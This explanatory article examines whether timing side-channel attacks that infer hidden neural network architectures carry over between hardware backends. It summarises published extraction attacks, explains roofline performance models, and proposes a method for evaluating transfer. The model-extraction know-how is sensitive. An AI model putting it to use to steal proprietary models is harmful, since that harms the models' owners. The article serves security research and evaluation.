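# Whether Timing Attacks on Neural Networks Transfer Between Hardware Backends

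## What a timing attack on a neural network measures

The time a neural network takes to produce an answer depends partly on its design. Deep networks usually take longer than shallow ones, and wide layers take longer than narrow ones. Someone who cannot look inside a network, perhaps because a company offers it only as a web service, can therefore time it and try to infer its design. Security researchers call this a timing attack. It is a kind of side-channel attack, which uses information leaking from how a computation runs (its time, power draw or memory use) rather than from its output.

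The usual aim of a timing attack on a neural network is model extraction, which means recovering a hidden model's architecture, weights or behaviour. Most model extraction uses the model's outputs. The attacker sends many queries and trains a substitute model on the answers, as *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes. Runtimes provide a different kind of evidence, but they depend on the machine as well as the network, so an attacker who has learned to interpret them on one machine may misread them on another.

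### One inference, from operator to kernel

ResNet-18 is a small convolutional network that classifies images. Running it once on an input is called an inference. Mathematically, an inference is a sequence of operators, which are single steps such as a matrix multiplication or a convolution. A convolution slides small filters over an image and sums the products. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* divides operators into three groups. Elementwise operators treat each number separately, reductions such as pooling summarise a range of numbers, and dot products include convolutions and fully connected layers.

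An operator is a mathematical operation that code must carry out on a chip. On a GPU, the graphics processor that runs many neural networks, that code is a kernel, a low-level routine that performs all or part of an operator. (Some papers also use "kernel" to mean a convolution's filter.) The chip, driver, kernel library, framework and compiler together make up the backend.

The PyTorch framework includes a profiler that lists the operators and kernels in a run, with their times. *PyTorch Profiler* (Raikundalia, 2021) shows these listings for one ResNet-18 inference on a batch of five images, on three backends: a CPU, a GPU running NVIDIA's CUDA software, and an Intel GPU, which PyTorch labels XPU.

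| Backend | Total time | Time in convolution | Share of total | Main routines behind the convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 57.5 ms | 31.9 ms | 56% | `mkldnn_convolution` |
| CUDA | 11.7 ms | 10.5 ms | 90% | `im2col_kernel` and two `sgemm` kernels |
| XPU | 2.6 ms | 1.9 ms | 73% | `gen_conv` and `conv_reorder` |

The mathematics is the same in all three rows and includes 20 convolutions. Under CUDA, one kernel rearranges the image data so that the convolution becomes a matrix multiplication, which the `sgemm` kernels perform. The XPU backend has a dedicated convolution kernel, plus a reordering kernel that runs 60 times and takes 15% of the total time. Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's output, takes about a quarter of the time on the CPU and 17% on the XPU.

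Raikundalia does not name the machines, so we can't tell from the totals which chip is faster. A runtime profile is the recorded times, counts and resource use of a network's execution on one backend, and here the same network has three quite different profiles.

### Recording known networks, then matching the hidden one

An attacker can infer little from a runtime without something to compare it with. In a profiled attack, the attacker first measures known networks on their own machine, the profiling device, and fits a statistical model that links the measurements to the networks. The attacker then measures the hidden network on the target device and uses the fitted model to find the most likely match.

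Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) follow this procedure closely in *Guess My Weight*, which uses a power attack to recover a single weight of a tiny four-layer network on an Arm microcontroller. They recorded 50,000 power traces while the chip ran 500 random sets of weights, with the targeted weight known each time. Then they fixed the weights, measured again, and looked for the value that best explained the new traces. With 263 or more traces, the method found the exact 32-bit value every time. Their threat model gives the attacker a device of the same type as the target, but in the experiment they used the same board for both phases and reprogrammed it in between.

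That setting favors the attacker, but it is not unusual. According to *Profiling Resilient to Change in Probe Position* (2026), the standard assumption for profiled attacks is full access to a clone of the target device, and researchers have often overlooked whether a profile carries over to other devices.

Anwar, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *InferNet*, applied the same two phases to whole architectures. They profiled 90 known networks, from image classifiers to language models, 20 times each on each of two GPUs, for 3,600 profiles in all. They trained simple classifiers on three quarters of the profiles and tested them on the rest, which came from the same two GPUs. With complete profiles, the attack identified the right architecture every time.

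These profiles contain far more than a total time. Anwar and colleagues assume that the attacker can run NVIDIA's profiling tool on the target machine. The tool lists the name of every kernel, how often it ran and for how long. Related networks can have very different profiles. GoogLeNet spent 32% of its GPU time in one kernel that uses the Winograd method, a shortcut for small convolutions, while its successor InceptionV3 spent 39% in a kernel based on Fourier transforms.

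### What the attacker can recover

The InferNet classifier always returns one of 90 architecture names, which make up its candidate set. If the hidden network is not in that set, this kind of classifier still returns a name, but a wrong one. A score means little unless the reader knows the candidate set. Anwar and colleagues list six earlier attacks that also choose from a set, with between 5 and 20 candidates each. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of trials in which the attack identifies the exact architecture. Family accuracy counts any answer from the right family, such as ResNet.

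Other attacks reconstruct the network layer by layer, so they need no list. One is Cache Telepathy, which Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi describe in *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026). The attacker runs a program on the same CPU as the victim and watches the shared cache for calls to matrix-multiplication routines. The pattern of calls gives the dimensions of each matrix, which constrain the layer. For example, a 64 × 576 filter matrix in a layer with 64 input channels implies 3 × 3 filters, because 576 / 64 = 9. For the image classifier VGG-16, the attack cut the possible architectures from 5.4 trillion to 16. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) describes a similar attack that uses a $3 magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable and works even on randomly generated designs. Both attacks need a signal that separates one layer from the next, which a single total time does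 not provide.

A network's architecture is the types of layers it has, their sizes and their connections, while its weights are the numbers set by training. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights normally run the same operators on arrays of the same size, so they take nearly the same time, unless the software skips multiplications by zero. Timing therefore mostly reveals architecture. *CloakLM* (2026) describes timing attacks through shared data links as "limited to coarse properties like model size or architecture".

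On very simple chips, timing can also reveal a network's weights. *Leaky Nets* (2021) targets an ATmega328P microcontroller, on which the time for one floating-point multiplication depends on the digits of the weight. To extract weights from larger chips, attackers have turned to physical signals. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from Nvidia Jetson devices through electromagnetic emissions, which Mohammadi and colleagues report took around 15 million traces and ten days.

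Anwar and colleagues argue that knowing a model's architecture alone is more useful to an attacker than it used to be, because many developers now fine-tune a public pretrained model. An attacker who identifies that public model can download most of the rest of the developer's model.

### A worked example: depth from total time

*Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels* (Duddu, Samanta and colleagues, 2018) describes an attacker who sends inputs to a hidden network, measures only the total time of an inference, and estimates the network's depth. The attacker uses the timing only to estimate this number, not to choose from a candidate set or reconstruct the layers.

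Work inside a layer can run at least partly in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it. The total time is therefore the sum of the layers' times and should grow with the number of layers. The attacker collects pairs of time and depth, (T₁, K₁) to (T_N, K_N), from known networks and fits a regression that gives the expected depth K for a measured time t.

For the profiling phase, Duddu and colleagues built 100 networks of various depths and layer sizes and timed them on an Intel Xeon Gold 5115, a 40-core server processor. Each reported time is an average over 20 runs. They used a processor counter that excludes unrelated programs, so their measurements were cleaner than those a remote customer could make.

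Running time depends on the sizes of a network's layers as well as its depth. In a sample of their data, one 16-layer VGG variant took 0.86 seconds, while one 19-layer variant took 0.55. So they compared five regression methods for predicting depth. The best was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It had an R² of 0.865, meaning it accounted for 86.5% of the variance in depth, and a mean squared error of 3.77.

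A mean squared error of 3.77 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.9 layers. Together the two figures imply that the depths in the data had a standard deviation of about 5.3 layers, so an attacker who always guessed the average would typically be off by that much. Timing therefore makes the guess much more accurate, but it does not reliably give the exact depth.

Duddu and colleagues then ran the attack on three small VGG-style networks. Their depth counts include the max-pooling layers, which have no weights.

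| True depth | Measured time | Random forest estimate | After rounding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.036 s | 8.8 | 9 |
| 11 | 0.107 s | 10.15 | 11 |
| 13 | 0.186 s | 12.8 | 13 |

They report all three as correct, but that depends on always rounding up, since ordinary rounding would turn 10.15 into 10. Three similar networks are also weak evidence, and the error across the larger dataset is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy.

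The depth inferred from timing narrowed an automated search, which tried 50 architectures for each target and trained them to imitate the target's answers. The best substitutes came within five percentage points of the targets' accuracy (86.06% against 88.03% for the first). They were not copies of the targets; the first substitute, for example, has 535,114 parameters, while its target has 309,290.

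Duddu and colleagues write that "the adversary requires the same processor as the target model". They think an attacker can meet this requirement because cloud providers publish their hardware specifications and rent the machines to anyone. They also describe the timing dataset as "specific to a particular hardware". The dataset is specific to the input size too. A VGG network took 0.44 seconds on the small greyscale digits of the MNIST dataset and 0.64 seconds on the slightly larger colour images of CIFAR-10.

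Memory delays, competition between threads and poor caching all affect runtime. Duddu and colleagues assume that these affect every network in the same way because "the hardware used for all the models is same".

Even on one machine this is only roughly true. In Raikundalia's CPU listing, ResNet-18's 3 × 3 convolutions with 64 channels average about 2.0 milliseconds and those with 256 channels about 1.6, although each convolution needs 115.6 million multiplications per image. A regression can still work despite such differences as long as the profiling device and the target device share them, because the attacker's profiling measurements already include them.

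The dependence is easier to see in a newer attack on language models. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, time how long a model takes to respond to long prompts and fit the formula

T ≈ β · L · ℓ² · d + α

where L is the number of layers, ℓ the prompt length and d the width of the model's internal representation, which they estimate separately. The constants β and α come from reference models of known depth. Everything about the backend goes into β, including memory bandwidth, numerical precision and the efficiency of the kernels, along with some details of the architecture. To find the depth, the attacker solves the formula for L. Suppose the target machine is twice as fast as the one behind the reference timings and α is negligible. The true β is then half the fitted one, and an attacker who does not correct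 for it reports half the real number of layers. Ellis and colleagues themselves list the need for "a calibrated serving stack" among the limitations.

The ResNet-18 listings suggest that timing one known network on two machines is not enough to convert other networks' runtimes from one machine to the other, because operators do not all speed up by the same factor. Convolution ran 17 times faster on the XPU than on the CPU, and batch normalisation ran 34 times faster. Two networks with different mixtures of these operators would speed up by different amounts, and the slower one on the CPU could be the faster one on the XPU.

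An attack transfers if it succeeds on a target device after training only on a different profiling device. Duddu and colleagues avoid the need for transfer by requiring both devices to have the same processor. How much of the attack still works when the processors differ?

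## Why the same network runs at different relative speeds on different hardware

An attacker can correct for a target device that runs every network faster by the same factor. If the target is exactly twice as fast as the profiling device, the attacker can double each runtime from the target and compare the result with the old profiles. Timing one known network on both machines would be enough to find the factor. The candidate networks' runtimes keep the same order and ratios, so an attacker who could tell the networks apart on the profiling device can still do so on the target.

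Moving a network to a different device speeds up some operators more than others, as with convolution and batch normalisation in the ResNet-18 listings, so the attacker needs to know which operators gain most.

### The roofline approximation

To run an operator, a chip has to do arithmetic and has to move data between its memory and its processors. It can do both at once, so the operator takes roughly as long as the slower of the two, plus a fixed cost for launching the kernel:

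time ≈ max(F / P, Q / W) + launch overhead

Here F is the number of arithmetic operations, P the chip's peak arithmetic rate, Q the number of bytes the operator moves, and W the memory bandwidth. Engineers call this the roofline model. They usually give P in TFLOP/s (trillions of floating-point operations per second).

This example compares two networks on two hypothetical devices. Device A can do 10 TFLOP/s and move 500 GB/s, and device B can do 40 TFLOP/s and move 1,000 GB/s. Network X needs 20 billion operations (20 GFLOP) and moves 0.2 GB of data. Network Y needs 5 GFLOP and moves 0.8 GB. For simplicity, the example treats each network as one large operator and ignores launch overhead.

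| | Arithmetic | Data movement | Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| X on device A | 2.0 ms | 0.4 ms | 2.0 ms |
| Y on device A | 0.5 ms | 1.6 ms | 1.6 ms |
| X on device B | 0.5 ms | 0.2 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Y on device B | 0.125 ms | 0.8 ms | 0.8 ms |

X is slower than Y on A but faster on B. Arithmetic limits X, so it runs four times as fast on B, which has four times A's compute. Data movement limits Y, so it runs only twice as fast on B, which has twice A's bandwidth. An attacker who learned on A that X is the slower network would misidentify both networks on B. Rescaling doesn't help either. If the attacker times X on both devices, finds a factor of 4 and applies it to Y's 0.8 ms on B, the estimate for Y on A is 3.2 ms, twice the actual time.

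An operator's arithmetic intensity, F / Q, is the number of operations it performs per byte it moves. The operator is compute-bound if its intensity is above the chip's ridge point, P / W, which is the ratio of compute to bandwidth, and memory-bound if it is below. The ridge point is 20 operations per byte on device A and 40 on device B. X performs 100 operations per byte, so it is compute-bound on both devices, and Y performs about 6, so it is memory-bound on both. An operator with an intensity of 30 is compute-bound on A but memory-bound on B, and it runs three times as fast on B.

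In this model, an operator's speed-up lies between the ratio of the two devices' bandwidths and the ratio of their compute peaks. If the devices have the same ridge point, those ratios are equal and every operator speeds up by the same factor. Otherwise, the relative runtimes of two operators can change by at most the larger ridge point divided by the smaller. For devices A and B that limit is a factor of 2, and the relative runtimes of operators X and Y change by the full factor.

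Real kernels do not switch so sharply between the two limits. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Runtime-Based Computational Performance Predictor for Deep Neural Network Training*, present Habitat, a tool that times a network on one GPU and predicts its training time on another. For simple operators, Habitat blends the two ratios:

speed-up ≈ (bandwidth ratio)^γ × (compute ratio)^(1−γ)

The exponent γ is close to 1 for an operator that does little arithmetic per byte, 0.5 at the new device's ridge point, and close to 0 for an operator that does a lot. For the compute ratio, Habitat uses the GPU's clock rate and the number of groups of threads it can run at once. With a compute ratio of 4 and a bandwidth ratio of 2, the formula gives 0.57 ms for X on device B and 0.76 ms for Y. The gap between X and Y is narrower than in the table, but their order still reverses.

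Launch overhead also makes speed-ups unequal, because a faster GPU does little to reduce it. Suppose X and Y each launch 100 kernels, and each launch takes 3 microseconds. This adds 0.3 ms on either device. X's speed-up then falls from 4 to 2.9, and a network made of many tiny kernels would hardly speed up. Yao, Kim and colleagues (2026) find in *KernelSight-LM*, a simulator for language models, that such overheads depend on the server's CPU and serving software. Two servers with the same GPU can therefore run a small network at different speeds.

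### Which GPUs should behave alike

Anwar and colleagues ran InferNet on a Tesla T4 and a Quadro RTX 8000. NVIDIA's data sheet for the T4 (2019) lists 8.1 TFLOP/s for 32-bit arithmetic, 65 TFLOP/s for mixed 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, and a bandwidth of 300 GB/s. A later NVIDIA sheet (2021) lists the bandwidth as "up to 320GB/sec". The RTX 8000 is usually listed at about 16.3 and 130 TFLOP/s for the same two kinds of arithmetic, with a bandwidth of 672 GB/s.

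The 16-bit figures below for the newer data-centre GPUs come from Yao and colleagues. The H100's 32-bit figure comes from *Forecasting GPU Performance for Deep Learning Training and Inference* (Lee, Phanishayee and Mahajan, 2024).

| GPU | Bandwidth | Operations per byte, 32-bit | Operations per byte, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla T4 | 300–320 GB/s | 25–27 | 203–217 |
| Quadro RTX 8000 | 672 GB/s | 24 | about 194 |
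| H100 | about 3,400 GB/s | about 20 | about 290 |
| H200 | 4,800 GB/s | – | 206 |
| GB200 | 8,000 GB/s | – | 281 |

Timing attacks should transfer best between the T4 and the RTX 8000. The RTX 8000 has 2.0 times the T4's 32-bit compute and 2.1 to 2.2 times its bandwidth, so nearly every operator should run about twice as fast. The GB200 has about 35 times the T4's compute but only 25 to 27 times its bandwidth, so the relative runtimes of two operators could shift by up to 40%. Some other pairs differ much more in their ratio of compute to bandwidth. Among the 13 GPUs that Yao and colleagues list, this ratio for 16-bit compute ranges from about 117 for the A10G, a 2021 cloud GPU, to about 463 for the GB10, a small desktop chip.

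At 16-bit precision, the H200's ratio of compute to memory bandwidth is even closer to the T4's than the RTX 8000's is. The H200 has about 15 times the T4's compute and 15 to 16 times its bandwidth, so the roofline model predicts an almost uniform speed-up from the T4, a 70-watt card from 2018, to the H200, a data-centre GPU two generations newer. The real speed-up is probably less uniform, because the chips also differ in their caches, their matrix units and the kernels written for them, which the model leaves out. The T4 and the RTX 8000 share NVIDIA's Turing architecture, which is a better reason to expect an attack to transfer between them than their similar ratios.

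### How far measured runtimes depart from the data sheets

Yu and colleagues tested the simplest kind of rescaling on DCGAN, a network that generates images. They timed one training step on a T4 and multiplied by the ratio of peak compute to predict the time on other GPUs. These predictions were off by 42.5% to 64.9%. Habitat's average error for the same GPUs was 10.2%.

DCGAN is too light a network to keep a large GPU busy. It trained only 1.1 times as fast on a V100, then a leading data-centre GPU, as on a 2080Ti, a desktop card. For GNMT, a heavier translation network, Habitat predicted that a V100 would be up to 4.0 times as fast as a P4000 workstation card, and a T4 up to 1.4 times as fast. These are training times, which include a backward pass that inference omits, but a light network can underuse a large GPU during inference too.

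Lee and colleagues provide inference times for two language models, BERT-Large and GPT2-Large, on three GPUs:

| Model | L4 | A100 | H100 | Speed-up, L4 to A100 | Speed-up, A100 to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large, batch of 8 | 409.9 ms | 205.5 ms | 69.8 ms | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| GPT2-Large, batch of 4 | 1,276.3 ms | 535.8 ms | 215.0 ms | 2.4 | 2.5 |

An attacker who used BERT to find the conversion factor from the A100 to the H100 would be off by about 18% when applying it to GPT-2. But both models run 5.9 times as fast on the H100 as on the L4, so one conversion factor would work for both.

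This is not apparent from the data sheets. By Lee and colleagues' figures, the L4 and the H100 have very different 32-bit ridge points (104 and 20 operations per byte), while the A100's, at 13, is much closer to the H100's. All the measured speed-ups lie between the bandwidth ratio and the compute ratio, as the roofline model requires, but for the L4 and the H100 those ratios are 11.4 and 2.1, a wide range. BERT and GPT-2 are also similar networks, and on the H100 both spend most of their time in fully connected layers. A candidate set that mixes transformers with convolutional networks would probably show larger differences.

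Across six language models and eight GPUs, Lee and colleagues found that roofline predictions of inference time were wrong by 31% on average. An attacker who relied on them could easily confuse two networks whose true runtimes differ by less than about a third. Lee and colleagues' method, which keeps the roofline as a limit and learns how close each operator comes to it, cut the average error to 9.7%.

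According to *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026), predicting a network's latency on an H100 from measurements on an A100 is still unreliable, because differences in on-chip memory, scheduling, matrix units and cache policy have non-linear effects. Lee and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic for rough estimates. On GPUs that were new to their method, its average error was 8.1%. But the largest error was 28.2%, and an attacker can't tell which networks will have large errors.

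### Different kernels for the same operator

The roofline formula takes the number of operations and the number of bytes as given, but both depend on the kernel, and the backend may use different kernels for the same operator on different chips.

Convolution is the clearest case. A direct kernel for a 3 × 3 filter does nine multiplications per input channel for each output value, or 36 for a block of four outputs. A common version of the Winograd method computes the same four outputs with 16 multiplications, but it needs extra additions and some rearranging of the data. The ResNet-18 convolutions that nominally need 115.6 million multiplications would then need about 51 million. A third method applies a Fourier transform, which turns convolution into element-by-element multiplication. The amount of computation barely depends on filter size, so this method suits large filters. The fourth option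 is the matrix multiplication in ResNet-18's CUDA listing. For 3 × 3 filters, rearranging the image for this multiplication can make the input up to nine times as large, and so turn a compute-bound operator into a memory-bound one.

Frameworks usually leave this choice to a kernel library such as NVIDIA's cuDNN. Yu and colleagues point out that a library may choose by running a quick benchmark on the GPU. They call operators that use the same kernels on every GPU "kernel-alike" and the rest "kernel-varying". The kernel-varying operators are convolutions, matrix multiplications, fully connected layers and LSTMs (an older kind of layer for processing sequences). They made up 5% of the distinct operations in the study's five networks but 54% of the runtime. Habitat cannot simply scale these operators' times from one GPU to another, so it predicts them with a separate neural network for each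 operator type, trained on measurements from all six GPUs in the study.

Library developers write some kernels for a particular generation of chip. Anwar and colleagues found that the T4 and the RTX 8000 used largely the same kernels, which fits their common design. Many kernels in their T4 profiles even have "volta" in their names, after the generation before Turing. InferNet still lost accuracy when they trained it on one card and tested it on the other, so similar kernels do not guarantee transfer.

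Reduced-precision matrix units have a larger effect. The T4 has 320 of these units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, and older GPUs such as the P100 have none. When a T4 switches from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, each value takes half the space, so a memory-bound operator can run up to twice as fast. A compute-bound matrix multiplication can run up to eight times as fast, because the chip's peak throughput rises from 8.1 to 65 TFLOP/s. The relative runtimes of two operators can therefore change fourfold on the same chip.

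Yao and colleagues measured which operators depart most from the roofline by dividing each kernel's measured time by its roofline time, the shortest the chip allows, on six GPUs. For matrix multiplication, the ratio was about 1.3, and the highest value on any GPU was about 1.3 times the lowest. For attention, the operator that relates each token to the others in a language model, the ratio was 3 to 3.5 and varied by as much as a factor of 3.8 between GPUs. This is partly because the serving software runs different attention kernels on different GPUs. On the GB200 it used two, which differed considerably in efficiency.

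The depth attack by Ellis and colleagues relies on attention, the operator whose efficiency varies most between GPUs. Their formula grows with the square of the prompt length because attention compares every token with every other. Attention's share of the runtime also changes during a single request. In one example from Yao and colleagues, matrix multiplication took about 77% of kernel time while the model read the prompt, but attention came to dominate as the model generated a long answer.

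### Idle processors, batch size and clock speed

A GPU consists of many identical processors, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors. A matrix-multiplication kernel cuts its output into tiles and gives each processor a tile to compute. If there are more tiles than processors, the GPU computes them in waves. Unless the tiles divide evenly among the processors, some processors are idle in the last wave.

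A layer with a 1,280 × 1,536 output splits into 120 tiles of 128 × 128. If each processor handles one tile at a time, a T4 with 40 processors needs three waves, an A100 with 108 needs two, and an H100 with 132 needs one. Widening the output from 1,536 to 1,792 raises the count to 140 tiles, which take four waves on the T4 and two on both the A100 and the H100. The work grows by a sixth, but the runtime grows by a third on the T4, stays the same on the A100 and doubles on the H100.

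Real processors can work on several tiles at once, which makes these steps less pronounced, but Yao and colleagues found the effect large enough to include in their roofline. They multiply the arithmetic time by ⌈B/N⌉ × N/B, where B is the number of tiles and N the number of processors. For the wider layer, that correction is 1.14 on the T4, 1.54 on the A100 and 1.89 on the H100. The steps in running time can hide a difference between two networks on one GPU and exaggerate it on another.

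Larger batches produce more tiles, which keep more of the processors busy. Lee and colleagues ran one of BERT's matrix multiplications on an H100 and found that it reached 53% of peak compute at a batch size of 32 and 86% at 512, though utilisation was slightly lower at 128 than at 64. A small GPU fills up sooner, so the gap between a small and a large GPU tends to widen as the batch grows. In the same study, doubling BERT's batch from 8 to 16 raised the H100's advantage over the L4 from 5.9x to 6.3x. Anwar and colleagues profiled one input at a time because an attacker would not know the victim's batch size. If the victim does use batches, the profiles will be wrong even on identical hardware.

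Data-sheet peaks also assume a clock speed that the chip may never reach. The T4 has 2,560 arithmetic cores, each able to do two operations per cycle, so its data-sheet peak of 8.1 TFLOP/s requires a clock of about 1,580 MHz. In the InferNet profiles, the T4's clock averaged 563 MHz while it ran GoogLeNet and 752 MHz while it ran RoBERTa, a much larger language model. At those speeds, the T4 can do at most 2.9 and 3.9 TFLOP/s, respectively.

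Those averages probably include some idle time, but the highest clock readings also differ, at 585 and 1,125 MHz. The two networks' power draw peaked at 32 and 57 watts, below the T4's 70-watt limit, so it is more likely that GoogLeNet finished before the clock had time to rise. A longer run on the same card might be faster per inference, though on a hot or busy server it could be slower.

### Signals that depend less on the device

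If runtimes are so sensitive to hardware, an attacker might do better to measure how much data a network moves. A convolutional layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters has 36,864 weights, which take up 147,456 bytes at four bytes each, whatever the speed of the chip.

In the InferNet profiles, copying data from main memory to the GPU over ten inferences on the T4 took 3.9 ms for GoogLeNet and 286 ms for RoBERTa. Anwar and colleagues report about 6 million and 355 million parameters for the two networks, or roughly 24 MB and 1.4 GB at 32-bit precision. If most of the copying was a single transfer of the weights, the data moved at about 6 GB/s for GoogLeNet and 5 GB/s for RoBERTa. The copying time depends on the link between the two memories, but it grows roughly in proportion to the size of the network, so a different link on another machine would change both times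 by a similar factor.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues make a general argument along these lines in *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction* (2022). They reviewed eight earlier attacks on CPUs, GPUs and reconfigurable chips, which used signals such as cache activity, memory traffic and kernel runtimes. They call these signals architecture hints, or "Arch-hints", and argue that they all come from the movement of data through the hardware. To be useful to an attacker and count as an Arch-hint, a signal must also differ recognisably between layers and stay stable from one run to the next.

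Wang and colleagues studied unified memory, where a GPU fetches data from main memory only when a kernel first needs it. An ordinary program copies the data over in advance, so a kernel's runtime is fairly stable. Under unified memory, the runtime also includes the wait for missing data, which overlaps with the computation and varies between runs. When they ran one small network ten times on a Titan RTX, runtime and memory traffic no longer predicted a layer's type well, but the amount of data fetched predicted it much better. For convolutional layers, that amount almost equalled the size of the filters. An attack that combined the amount of data fetched with the delays from fetching recovered the sequence of layers with 95% accuracy for almost all of the test networks.

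The claim that all leakage comes from data movement seems too strong. In the roofline example, network X takes 2.0 ms on device A because of its arithmetic, and halving the data it moves would not change that time. On the ATmega microcontroller in *Leaky Nets*, the leak came from how long a single multiplication took. Wang and colleagues measured their signals on one GPU, so they do not show that the signals carry over to other devices. They also found that a change in memory management can spoil signals that worked before.

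The amount of data a kernel moves to and from memory can also depend on the hardware. *Estimating GPU Roofline Arithmetic Intensity with Off-the-Shelf LLMs and Compiler Artifacts* (Bolet, Georgakoudis et al., 2026) measured this traffic for lavaMD, a particle-simulation kernel. The same code moved 290 MB on an A10 GPU but about 150 MB on an A100 or H100. The kernel reads the same data repeatedly, so a chip that keeps more of it in cache fetches less from memory. Habitat assumes that a kernel's arithmetic intensity is the same on every GPU, which is wrong by a factor of almost two for lavaMD. LavaMD is not a neural network, but matrix multiplication, which neural networks rely on, also reuses its inputs heavily.

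The size of the weights should be a more portable signal than the traffic between a GPU and its memory, because it does not depend on the cache. It does change if the victim stores the weights at lower precision. A network's total memory footprint is less reliable because it also includes working space, and some convolution kernels need much more of that than others. To measure any of these signals, an attacker needs access to the machine's memory or data links, which a customer who can only time a web service does not have.

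Anwar and colleagues found that removing memory operations from the kernel data lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point for nearly all of their classifiers. But they trained and tested these classifiers on the same GPU, where kernel times alone were already enough. When they tested InferNet across GPUs, they used only the 25 best non-memory features, so they did not learn whether memory signals would have transferred better.

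## How to test whether an attack transfers, and how to read claims that it does

Data sheets can suggest which devices run networks at similar relative speeds, but only an experiment can show whether an attack trained on one device works on another. Although this experiment is simple, published papers often report a different one and describe the result as "portable" or "general".

### The test

To test transfer from device A to device B:

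1. Fix the software. Both devices should run the same driver, kernel library, framework and compiler, with the same numerical precision, batch size and input size.
2. Record the candidate networks on A, and train the attack on those recordings alone. Every choice counts as training, including which measurements to keep and which classifier to use.
3. Test the finished attack on fresh recordings from A. This gives the same-device accuracy.
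4. Test the same attack, unaltered, on recordings of the same networks from B. This gives the transfer accuracy.
5. Work out the chance level, which is the best score an attacker could get without measuring anything.
6. Change one part of the backend at a time and test again.

With 20 equally common candidate architectures, the chance level is 5%. If one architecture makes up 40% of the test, an attacker can score 40% by always naming it, so the chance level is 40% however many candidates there are.

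Changing one part at a time shows where a loss of accuracy comes from. A tester can sensibly start with a second card of the same model, which shows how much two supposedly identical devices differ. The tester can then try a different GPU with the same software, and finally return to device A and change the driver, library or framework. When two machines differ in several ways at once, as with Anwar and colleagues' T4 in Google's cloud and RTX 8000 in a local server, the GPU may not be the only cause of a drop in accuracy.

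A tester can't always isolate the chip's effect, because the kernel library may choose different kernels on a new GPU. Listing the kernels that ran on each device at least shows whether this happened.

The number of networks in the test matters more than the number of recordings. A test with 10 networks and 20 recordings of each has 200 results, but it is closer to 10 independent trials than to 200. If device B makes one network look like another, it will probably do so in all 20 recordings of that network.

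### Retained advantage

A transfer accuracy of 50% could be a good result or a poor one, depending on the chance level and on how well the attack worked in the first place. A simple way to combine the three numbers is the retained advantage:

retained advantage = (transfer accuracy − chance) / (same-device accuracy − chance)

Suppose an attack chooses among 20 equally common architectures, so chance accuracy is 5%, and it is 95% accurate on device A and 50% accurate on device B. Its retained advantage is (50 − 5) / (95 − 5), or 50%. With only four candidates, chance would be 25%, and the same two accuracies would give (50 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 36%.

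Retained advantage can be negative. In the roofline example, an attack trained on device A would misidentify both networks on device B, which gives a value of −100%.

The ratio is unreliable when the same-device accuracy is close to chance, because a difference of one or two points can then change it greatly. It can also make a weak attack look strong. With 20 candidates, an attack that falls from 30% to 28% accuracy retains 92% of its advantage over chance but is still wrong 72% of the time. A paper should therefore report the accuracies as well as the ratio.

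The same calculation works for changes other than a new device. In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022) attacked image classifiers on the Jetson Nano, a small NVIDIA computer for devices such as cameras and robots. A monitoring tool on the board reports memory use and the load on the CPU and GPU, and doesn't require administrator rights. They used their own classifier to identify the target's architecture family from these readings, out of eight families such as ResNet and VGG. It was right 99% of the time when nothing else was running. They then tested the same classifier, unchanged, with an encryption program running in the background.

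| Data the background program encrypts | Accuracy | Retained advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MB | 86.4% | 85% |
| 50 MB | 42.6% | 35% |
| 100 MB | 16.9% | 5% |

The families were equally common in the test, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. An accuracy of 16.9% is only 4.4 percentage points higher, so the attack has lost almost all of its original advantage. Patwari and colleagues consider the 100 MB case unlikely in practice, because such a program would also slow the victim's network considerably.

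### How a good score can mislead

The most serious mistake is to let data from the target device into the training. Suppose three networks take 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds on device A, and 5, 10 and 15 on device B. If a researcher subtracts each device's average and divides by its standard deviation, the two sets become identical, and the attack transfers perfectly. But a real attacker has timed only the one hidden network on B and doesn't know the average there. If that network took 10 milliseconds, the attacker would mistake the second network for the first.

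Scaling a recording using only its own values is harmless, because an attacker could do it with a single recording from the victim. Patwari and colleagues do this when they rescale each recording to run from 0 to 1. Anwar and colleagues describe filling gaps and scaling features over the combined profiles from both of their GPUs. Pooling the data this way is a smaller problem than scaling each device separately, because it does not cancel the difference in speed. Choosing features from pooled data is worse, because it favours measurements that happen to behave alike on both devices, and an attacker without device B could not know which those are.

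Researchers can also inflate a result by trying many versions of an attack and reporting the best. If seven classifiers guess at random among ten architectures and each is tested 50 times, they average 10% accuracy, but the best of the seven will typically score about 16%. Anwar and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier, and Patwari and colleagues tried seven combinations of measurements. The table gives Patwari and colleagues' results on two other Jetson boards, the Xavier NX and the TX2. "Seen" networks are variants that were in the training data, and "unseen" networks are new members of the same families, such as ResNet-34 for a classifier trained on ResNet-18, -50 and -152.

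| Measurements | NX, seen | NX, unseen | TX2, seen | TX2, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, GPU and CPU | 98.5% | 79.8% | 98.9% | 95.6% |
| Memory | 98.6% | 76.8% | 99.7% | 88.8% |
| GPU | 94.5% | 79.0% | 97.5% | 60.6% |
| CPU | 83.2% | 65.2% | 90.8% | 89.6% |
| Memory and GPU | 98.9% | 86.6% | 99.5% | 93.4% |
| Memory and CPU | 98.2% | 77.4% | 97.9% | 94.0% |
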